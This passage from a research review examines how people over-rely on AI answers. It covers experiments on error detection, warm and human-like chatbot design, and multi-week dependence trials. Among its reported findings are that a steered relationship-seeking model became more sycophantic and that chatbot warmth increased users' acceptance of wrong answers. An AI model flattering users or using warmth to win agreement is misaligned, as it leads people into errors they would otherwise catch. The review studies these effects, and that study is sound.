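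People who missed an error of any kind trusted the AI about as much as people who saw sound reasoning. They rated their willingness to trust it with similar judgements at 3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.23 for those who saw sound reasoning and 1.99 for those who noticed an error. Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error, although it did not change how much they said they trusted the AI.

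Park and colleagues' figures give some idea of how much the share of errors that people miss could rise if a better model made only subtle ones, as in the earlier example. The study did not compare how well people detect stronger and weaker models' errors. Suppose a weak model produces 180 flawed explanations in every 1,000, with 60 of each kind. At the rates in the table, people would miss about 75 of them, or 42%. If a stronger model made only the 60 omissions, people would miss about 36, or 61%.

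It is unclear how closely real models follow this pattern. When the researchers examined explanations from six models, omissions were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. They were more frequent in the three commercial models than in the three small models that anyone can download. This fits the idea that stronger models leave out more steps, but six models is a small sample, and a capable model may skip steps to be concise.

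Using a second AI as a checker helped less with omissions than with other errors. The six models caught 30% to 68% of omissions but 70% to 94% of contradictions. With a prompt that asked specifically about missing steps, the checker caught 90% of omissions but also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

### When the expert is wrong

These experiments assume that somebody knows the right answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that even specialists may not know it. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts who had already solved them. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one within about a day, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. Each answer was a number or a short list of numbers, so it was easy to compare with the expert's.

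OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly when it could search the web. The researchers had first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When they looked closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

An expert who disagrees with an AI about a hard problem can no longer assume that the AI is wrong, as experts could for most of the history of AI. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an expert gets 6% of problems wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong, never on the same problem. They will disagree on 8 problems in every 100, and the AI will be right on 6 of those. An expert who rejected the AI's answer at every disagreement would be mistaken three times out of four, which would be under-reliance even though it looked like careful oversight.

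Disagreement was still useful to the physicists because it made them check both solutions. But an expert and an AI can agree on a wrong answer, for instance because both took the same mistake from a published paper, and comparing their answers will not reveal the mistake.

The weaker models' errors were easier to recognise. One problem asked for a calculation in four-dimensional spacetime that closely resembled a published one in five dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both used the published formulas without adapting them, a mistake that Chandra and colleagues say would have been obvious to an expert. They describe the errors of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, as subtle. It once used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those stated in the problem, and another time drew a wrong conclusion about how quickly an infinite series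 converges.

This directly supports the idea that better models make less visible errors, but it rests on very few cases. Of Opus's four failures, one was on a problem that no model solved and in another it gave no answer, which leaves two subtle errors. The researchers themselves judged how noticeable each error was, and did not test whether other physicists would catch it. Strong models can also make obvious errors. Without web access, Astra failed on three further problems and wrongly dismissed two of them as impossible to solve, which a physicist who knew they had solutions would have noticed at once.

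Errors in the answer key can also distort measures of over-reliance. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, and the experts' answer key is wrong on 30 other questions. The key will mark 50 of the AI's answers as wrong. If users adopt 10 of the 20 real errors and all 30 of the correct answers marked wrong, their wrong-advice acceptance rate will appear to be 80% instead of 50%. The better the AI, the larger the share of its apparent errors that may be mistakes in the key. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by planting errors in the AI's answers, but those who study a strong model's natural errors on hard questions need to recheck the key wherever the model's answer differs from it.

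## Experiments that make the AI more human-like

Experimenters can give an AI a more human manner without changing how good its answers are. They usually alter one or more of four things:

- Wording: whether the AI calls itself "I", expresses feelings, or uses emojis and warm phrases.
- Conversational flow: whether it responds to the user's particular situation, asks follow-up questions and varies its pace.
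- Voice: whether it speaks its answers aloud.
- Name and avatar: whether it appears as "David" with a photograph, for example, or as a numbered bot with a picture of a computer.

The conclusions depend heavily on what the experimenters measured. Most experimenters asked people how human the AI seemed or how much they trusted it, and few recorded whether people adopted its wrong answers.

### Warm and neutral versions of the same answer

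*The Decision to Verify* did record this, in an experiment where 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

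The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the information the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. It added emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.03). For example, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one, although the data are compatible with anything from 52% to 80%.

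Warmth seems to have made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot in general, not worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the result for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If warmth does increase agreement in general, it would do harm when an AI is often wrong and some good when the AI is usually right and people doubt it too much.

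Warmth did not clearly lower people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who followed the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Warmth also did not clearly affect whether people checked.

When the researchers asked participants how they had decided what to trust, only seven mentioned the chatbot's manner, and four of those disliked it. The researchers concluded that warmth works subconsciously, although participants did notice it, rating the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one's at 4.78. The neutral rating is above the middle of the scale, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one.

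A human-like manner may also affect how people react to errors they notice, but the evidence conflicts. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designing human-like AI, cites other research in which human-likeness raised expectations, so a single failure made people angrier and less satisfied. If the second pattern is common, a human-like manner could increase over-reliance at first and reduce it after a visible mistake.

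Unlike rewriting an answer in a warm style, training a model to be warm may change the facts in its answers as well as the style. A later section covers this kind of training.

### False health advice in conversational form

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe misinformation. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational version. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People who got the more conversational version rated the information more credible.

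Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversational replies making people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Sundar also suggested that such replies seem tailored because they address the user's particular question. With human advisers, tailoring is often a sensible clue that advice is useful, since a doctor who addresses a patient's own symptoms is probably more useful than one who recites general advice, but a language model can tailor a false answer as easily as a true one.

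The size of the harm is uncertain because the outcome was a rating. Someone may find the ginger claim slightly more believable when a friendly chatbot makes it and still have no intention of refusing chemotherapy. Every participant also received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether conversation makes people more gullible or makes all statements more believable, true or false.

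*The Decision to Verify* describes two findings. Anderl and colleagues found that people judged information more credible, and were worse at detecting its inaccuracies, when it came in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

#### A button for checking

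The same experiment tested a verification tool, which let people see whether evidence supported the chatbot's response. Participants randomly received one of four versions:

- no tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button they had to click before continuing
- a button they could click if they wanted to

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Credibility ratings fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

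People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so a low rating from them does not prove that checking changed their minds. The compulsory button is better evidence because everyone who received it had to click. But testing the tool only on false claims cannot establish whether it helps people tell true claims from false ones. If it lowered trust in correct advice just as much, it would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

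The tool also helps only the people who use it. If half of all users never click an optional button, and those are the users who trust the chatbot most, the people who need the tool will benefit least. *The Decision to Verify* similarly found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

### Saying "I" and speaking aloud

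Designers of earlier voice assistants often avoided the word "I", and Apple's guidance for Siri advised against personal pronouns. Chatbots now use "I" routinely. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues tested the use of "I" together with a synthetic voice.

The 2,165 American participants clicked to send 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers except for the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice read them.

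The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy people considered the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

Using "I" did not make the system seem more human, and its effects on the other ratings varied by subject. Answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky with "I", while answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert in the medication answers and a personal opinion in the career answers. *Humanizing Machines* cites this experiment among its evidence that first-person pronouns and emotive language increase credibility and lower perceived risk, which is a broader claim than the results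 support. The test was also weak because people who saw nearly the same opening 20 times may have stopped reading it.

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used the same design with 1,530 people from four generations. Participants again rated the system as more human-like and accurate when it used voice, and its use of "I" again had no general effect. People aged 18 to 26 considered the system less human, less trustworthy and less accurate than older people did. But the effects of voice did not differ between generations, so the youngest group's greater scepticism apparently did not reduce its effect on them.

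The voice may have worked by seeming human, but people who heard the answers also read them, and receiving the same information twice may alone have made it more convincing. Testing a plainly robotic voice would help separate the two explanations.

These experiments also provide little evidence about today's more realistic speech. They used a voice that read out finished text, whereas a chatbot that holds a spoken conversation can respond to interruptions and to a user's tone. Such a chatbot could have a stronger effect, or people might find it unsettling. The next section describes a four-week trial that included a voice version.

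Companies and journalists can also make an AI seem human by the way they describe it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose which of two fictional products they would trust. One description used human terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product described in human terms, and the kind of product affected their choices more than the wording did. Nobody used the products, so this result applies to advertising and news reports.

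### Human-like design across countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested several cues together in the largest of these experiments, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday topics such as food. About 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree.

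However, when the researchers asked in an open question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness. 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's understanding of their perspective and 23% its response speed. Questionnaire ratings may therefore make people appear to hold beliefs about AI minds that they had hardly considered.

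People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan fell in the lower group, although some scholars expect Japanese people to accept human-like machines readily because Japanese religious traditions attribute spirit to objects. The researchers formed the two groups after seeing the results. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, which could explain part of the gap.

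The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning people within each country to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers created these versions by varying two sets of features separately. There were 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil.

| Features | Machine-like setting | Human-like setting |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A robot emoji, steady quick replies and a neutral tone | A human emoji, a local name equivalent to "Alex", varied reply speed and length, and informal language with emojis |
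| Sociability | Factual replies focused on the task | Warmth, empathy, social follow-up questions and a personality that adapts to the user's style |

The human-like design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.21 points out of 5, sociability alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. Neither made the chatbot seem more intelligent, competent or conscious.

#### Money sent to a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used an economic game to measure trust through behaviour. Each participant had 100 points, worth 2.5 cents each, and could send any number to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI then decided how many to return. If a participant sent 40 points, the AI received 120. The participant then finished with 120 points if the AI returned 60, or 60 points if it returned nothing.

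People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (p = 0.97). The comparison included nearly 1,200 people, so any average effect is likely small. People did not report more trust overall either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this is because the human-like features did not make the chatbot seem more competent or more aligned with the user's goals.

The game is a poor measure of over-reliance because it measures whether participants expect the AI to be generous. Someone may doubt a chatbot's generosity and still believe what it says about medicine. The conversations were also about harmless subjects, so participants had little reason to weigh the chatbot's advice.

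Engagement did rise, and people wrote longer messages to the most human-like version, mainly because it wrote more itself. A wordy chatbot with no human features might have had the same effect. Participants also had only one conversation, so the experiment could not show whether people are more likely to return to a human-like chatbot.

#### Brazil and Japan

Some effects differed between countries in ways the averages don't show. In Brazil, human-like features increased people's engagement, their wish to use the chatbot again, their stated trust and their tendency to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, one version of the chatbot reduced all of these except engagement. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the same design may increase trust in one population and reduce it in another.

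That conclusion needs further testing. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers compared several outcomes across six countries without planning these analyses in advance, so some differences probably arose by chance. The negative results in Japan also came from a chatbot that had a human name and an informal style but stayed factual and did not try to build a relationship. Japanese participants may have disliked that mismatch rather than human-likeness in general.

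### Does seeing an AI as human make people trust it?

Warnings about human-like AI often assume that human-like design leads people to anthropomorphise the AI, that anthropomorphism increases their trust, and that greater trust makes them accept more errors. Experiments support well the claim that human-like design leads to anthropomorphism. The evidence that anthropomorphism increases trust is largely correlational, and correlations can mislead.

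In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot number, and a human or machine-like style of communication, making eight combinations.

The human communication style raised perceived human-likeness the most, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised it by about 0.20, and the name made no difference. The researchers also measured cognitive trust (confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability) and affective trust (a feeling that the adviser is warm and caring). No combination of cues clearly changed either kind of trust. But people who saw the adviser as more human tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

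Reani and colleagues interpret this as an indirect effect, in which the cues change how human the adviser seems, which then changes trust. If so, average trust should differ slightly between designs. Based on the published correlations, a person who rated the adviser one point more human reported about 0.41 points more affective trust. If human-likeness caused all of that difference, the human communication style should have raised affective trust by 0.29 × 0.41, or about 0.12 points. An experiment of this size would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting that increase. The absence of a clear effect on trust therefore does not rule out an indirect effect, but it does suggest that any effect of these cues is small.

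The correlation does not establish the chain either. The eight designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between people. It could have several causes:

- People who like technology may give an AI high ratings for everything.
- People who are satisfied with the advice may come to see the adviser as more human, which reverses the supposed direction.
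- The questionnaires may overlap. Warmth and care are human traits, so someone who attributes them to an adviser will tend to score high on both human-likeness and affective trust.

People who saw the adviser as more human also considered its recommendation slightly riskier (correlation 0.10). People with higher cognitive trust perceived less risk, which fits the chain, but this was not enough to reverse the overall relationship. The link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance.

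*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders. Participants reported seeing the chatbot as more human and trusting it more, but they may have trusted it more because they could adjust it.

#### Cues that separate human-likeness from trust

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that some changes to a chatbot raised either trust or human-likeness without raising the other. Their 115 participants, most of them around 20 years old, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot. For about half the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). They instructed the model to show each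 trait at a minimal, medium or maximal level.

The table shows the estimated change on a seven-point scale between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Trait | Change in human-likeness | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear change |

Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but didn't make people trust it more, while competence increased trust without making the chatbot seem more human. Trust also depended much more on competence than on warmth, which is encouraging because competence is a better reason to rely on an AI. But participants could see when the chatbot was incompetent, and AI errors are often harder to notice.

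Warmth raised trust in this experiment, unlike the cues in the financial experiment. This may be partly because each participant met every level of warmth and could compare them, whereas each investor saw only one adviser. Almost all of the increase in trust came between minimal and medium warmth. An ordinary chatbot is already fairly friendly, so making it friendlier might add little trust. Kadambi and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

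#### Competent or well-meaning?

The kind of trust that goes with human-likeness may also not be what leads people to believe false claims. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about vaccines. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check, and for some users it also explained its output. These were cues to capability because the extra functions made the assistant look more versatile without improving its summary.

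People noticed the extra functions, but neither these nor the explanations clearly made the assistant seem more intelligent, human or trustworthy. Adding visible features may therefore be a weak way to increase trust, at least during one brief encounter.

Mao and colleagues also found that people who considered the assistant more intelligent tended to see it as more human, and rated it as more able, honest and well-meaning. Among people who considered it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human still rated it as more well-meaning, though not clearly more honest or able. These are correlations too, but they suggest that researchers should not treat trust as a single quantity. Believing that an AI means well is a poor reason to accept its arithmetic, but that belief might matter more when someone asks whether to leave a partner, because a user who thinks the AI cares may not look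 for another opinion.

#### How much could pass along the chain

Even if every link were causal, the effect would shrink at each step. In the financial experiment, participants rated the fully human-like adviser as more human than the fully machine-like one by 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.59 gives an increase of 0.21 standard deviations in affective trust. Multiplying again by 0.425, the correlation between trust and reliance in the fact-checking study described earlier, gives a small increase in reliance of about 0.09 standard deviations. This is only a rough guide because the calculation combines different measures of trust from different tasks.

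The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* appears to have influenced people more than this. The experiment may have overestimated the effect, as experiments with few participants often do when they find an effect. Warmth may also influence people in ways other than increasing their trust. They may find it awkward to contradict a friendly adviser, or may take enthusiasm as a sign that the answer is certain.

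The test suggested earlier for polished answers, in which people know the AI's true error rate, would help separate these explanations. If they still accept more wrong answers from the warm version, a mistaken belief about its reliability is probably not the cause.

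## Trials that follow users for weeks

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single sitting, which is too short for anyone to form a habit or lose a skill. Longer trials can test for lasting dependence as well as over-reliance on particular answers. Researchers can detect dependence by taking the AI away and seeing whether people do worse than they did before they had it, or struggle to give it up. Trials lasting weeks have mostly measured dependence, so they provide little direct evidence about how often people accept wrong answers.

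### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied whether people learn to spot fake news by discussing it with an AI. Participants from the United States and the United Kingdom attended three sessions of about 40 minutes, at the start of the month, after two weeks and after four. Each session had three stages:

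1. Participants judged alone whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could search the web, and judged them again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The researchers removed six items that the chatbot had classified wrongly in testing. The chatbot argued for the right answer on the rest. Participants therefore saw no planted errors, so the study measured their dependence on an accurate assistant.

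The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed 67, after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The table shows how accuracy changed over the month. Its middle figure is inferred from the other published results.

| When participants judged the news | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Alone, before using the chatbot | −6.8 percentage points |
| With the chatbot | About −3 points |
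| Alone, just after using the chatbot | −15.3 points |

The 15-point fall in accuracy is measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a decline "compared to before the study started". Accuracy at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting skill, because participants had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. That measure fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

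Rani and colleagues suggest that people became briefly dependent or tired within each session and partly recovered before the next. This is plausible but uncertain. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 6 points by a rough calculation from the published figures, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Almost all of the larger fall came from fake items, on which accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real news stayed about the same, whereas it should have risen if participants had simply become more likely to call everything real.

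The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group doing the same task without AI. Such a group might also have got worse, perhaps from boredom or because the later fakes happened to be harder. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same objection, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Rani and colleagues also sorted participants by their written comments and labelled 21% "dependency developers", but they use the same remarks from one person to illustrate both this group and a group of "growing skeptics".

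#### How accuracy with and without AI can diverge

During the conversations, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 81% of the time, and people who started with the right answer kept it 99% of the time. At those rates, someone who gets 70% right alone would get about 94% right with the chatbot (0.99 × 70% + 0.81 × 30%). If that person's own accuracy fell to 60%, their accuracy with the chatbot would fall only to 92%. If they also accepted corrections more readily, switching 90% of the time instead of 81%, it would rise to 95%.

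An employer who recorded only the assisted results would see an improvement while the worker's own ability declined. The decline would show when the AI was unavailable, or when it was wrong and the worker could no longer tell. In the news study, however, accuracy with the chatbot did not rise over the month. The improvement from using it grew from 22.4 to 26.1 points only because people's accuracy before each conversation fell.

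### Losing a skill or failing to learn one

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) includes the comparison that the news study lacked, though over a shorter period. It reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. AI helped while people had it, but afterwards they performed worse on their own and gave up more readily. Liu suggests that people had come to expect immediate answers. The help was brief, so these trials cannot show whether the effect lasts.

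The results also vary between tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a randomised experiment in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also describes another experiment that detected neither a later loss of skill nor any learning.

Self-selection can make such effects look larger than they are. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Still, the AI users' assisted results overstated what they could do alone afterwards.

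Most of these experiments concern people who failed to learn something they might have learned, but the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier concerns doctors who already had the skill. After their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the detection of advanced growths did not clearly decline. Since nobody randomly assigned the AI, the fall may have had other causes.

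### Emotional dependence and time spent

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial on a different kind of dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

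The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. In single-session experiments, voice had made answers seem more accurate, but here it did not clearly make people more emotionally dependent. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. People who trusted the chatbot more, or were more socially attracted to it, tended to be more dependent on it.

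Only the comparison between assigned conditions is experimental. Heavy use may have made people dependent, but people may also have used the chatbot more because they were already becoming lonelier. Adjusting for their loneliness at the start does not settle this, because someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect.

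The lack of a significant effect does not prove that voice and personal conversation are harmless either. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day with the chatbot, and each of the nine combinations had only about 109 people. Everyone also had a chatbot, so the trial could not measure the effect of having one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned how long people went without AI, which avoided the problem of self-selected use. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The 14-day group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions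 they would otherwise have asked an AI.

This is better evidence that ordinary use can affect people's social lives, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. But people who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, so there is reason to doubt that time spent caused the bad outcomes among Fang and colleagues' heavy users. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

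Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. The break may therefore have changed how people thought about their AI use more than how much they used it.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

The strongest trial of human-likeness over time is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The model joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might at the relationship-seeking settings, and was cold and formal at the relationship-avoiding ones.

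The trial began with 2,028 British adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own emotional lives or government policy. The table shows average differences on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional compared with political conversation |
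|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Self-reported reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Helpfulness of the AI | No clear difference | −4.3 |

The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. Part of that difference comes from the measure, which combined how much people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. A conversation about a troubled marriage gives a person more to act on than a debate about taxes. But the gap also grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and people relied more on the emotional conversations even though they found them less helpful. Nobody recorded whether the advice was good, so these figures measure reliance, not over-reliance.

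People liked the relationship-seeking models less as the month went on. These models began 11 points ahead in how engaging people found them, and the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about each week's conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence on other things that people keep wanting even as they enjoy them less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. A month of conversations with relationship-seeking models had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

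At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Averaged across settings, relationship-seeking models did not clearly lead to more goodbyes, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

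Users' attachment peaked at 0.5 on a scale from 0, the unaltered model, to 1, the most relationship-seeking version in the trial. Kirk and colleagues estimated that a typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so making such a model more relationship-seeking could increase attachment until it reached about 0.5.

The steering left most of the model's test scores within 2% to 5% of normal, so the trial changed human-likeness while holding capability nearly fixed. It did not entirely separate human-likeness from accuracy, because relationship-seeking settings also made the model more sycophantic. People may have relied on the model more because it agreed with them.

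Activities other than chatbot use can also make people want to return. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Guingrich and Graziano, compared a companion chatbot with word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people did one or the other daily for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot.

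### Who drops out, and which model they used

People who stay in a long trial may differ from those who leave. For example, if those who find a chatbot tiresome leave, the remaining users will look more attached to it than the original group would have been. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided this problem, since 91% of the people who had at least one conversation reached the end and drop-out did not differ between versions. The news study analysed only 64% of its recruits. Zhao and colleagues reached 76% of the 14-day group at follow-up but 66% of the one-day group, so their follow-up results are less reliable than those from the two weeks of the trial.

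Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 37% of them again about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction because some people were more likely to return than others. This kind of correction relies on assumptions about why people left, which researchers cannot confirm without data from those people.

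The AI may also change during a trial. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) warns that companies update commercial models without announcing it. If users' trust changes after such an update, they may be responding to a different model. Kirk and colleagues could keep their model fixed because Meta had released it for anyone to run, but it was much smaller than the leading models even then. Replacing a model also affects ordinary users, who may spend months learning where it fails and then find that the new one fails elsewhere.

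### Whether experience improves calibration

None of these trials measured whether people got better over several weeks at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the news study, participants agreed with the chatbot more often as the month went on, but the chatbot was accurate, so the growing agreement could reflect well-calibrated trust rather than over-reliance.

The clearest evidence still comes from the five-conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people adjusted to an assistant's track record only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues cite older research on human advisers in which people sometimes adjusted without such feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. Users' own knowledge can therefore substitute for feedback, but it becomes less useful as AI surpasses them.

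Field studies suggest that people's trust in an AI can settle at a high level even when they know its faults. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes logistics professionals who came to trust an AI while recognising that it was imperfect. It also describes research in which chess players' improvement depended on how they chose to use an AI's feedback. Chess is unusually well suited to learning from feedback, because a player can test a move against an opponent and soon see the result.

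## Records of real use, surveys and incident reports

Researchers can also study over-reliance without running experiments. Usage logs record what many people did with AI answers, but rarely whether the answers were right. Surveys record what people believe about their own habits, and incident reports document cases where over-reliance caused harm. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes evidence from wide deployment as plentiful and cheap but prone to selection effects, so the people and tasks in the data may not be representative.

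### How often users question an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* analyses 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from two collections. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and WildChat holds conversations from ChatGPT users who had agreed to contribute them. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that somebody could check. A language model sorted these responses into three kinds:

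- Checking: the user asks for a source, a reason or confirmation, for example with "Are you sure?"
- Challenging: the user says the answer is wrong or offers a correction.
- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. The share was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

The true share of answers that users questioned could be higher, because someone who compares an answer with an official website and then asks the next question counts as accepting it. A human reviewer also agreed with only 81% of the language model's "accepting" labels, compared with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. If all the mislabelled acceptances were checks or challenges, users would have questioned nearly 40% of the answers.

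Nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, so the logs cannot show how often users accepted wrong advice. If 20% of the chatbots' answers were wrong, users who questioned 28.7% of all answers could have questioned every wrong one or none of them.

The researchers also looked at what the answers contained. A figure of 1.83 in the table means the ratio of checks to acceptances was 83% higher when the answer had that feature, after adjusting for topic, model and other differences.

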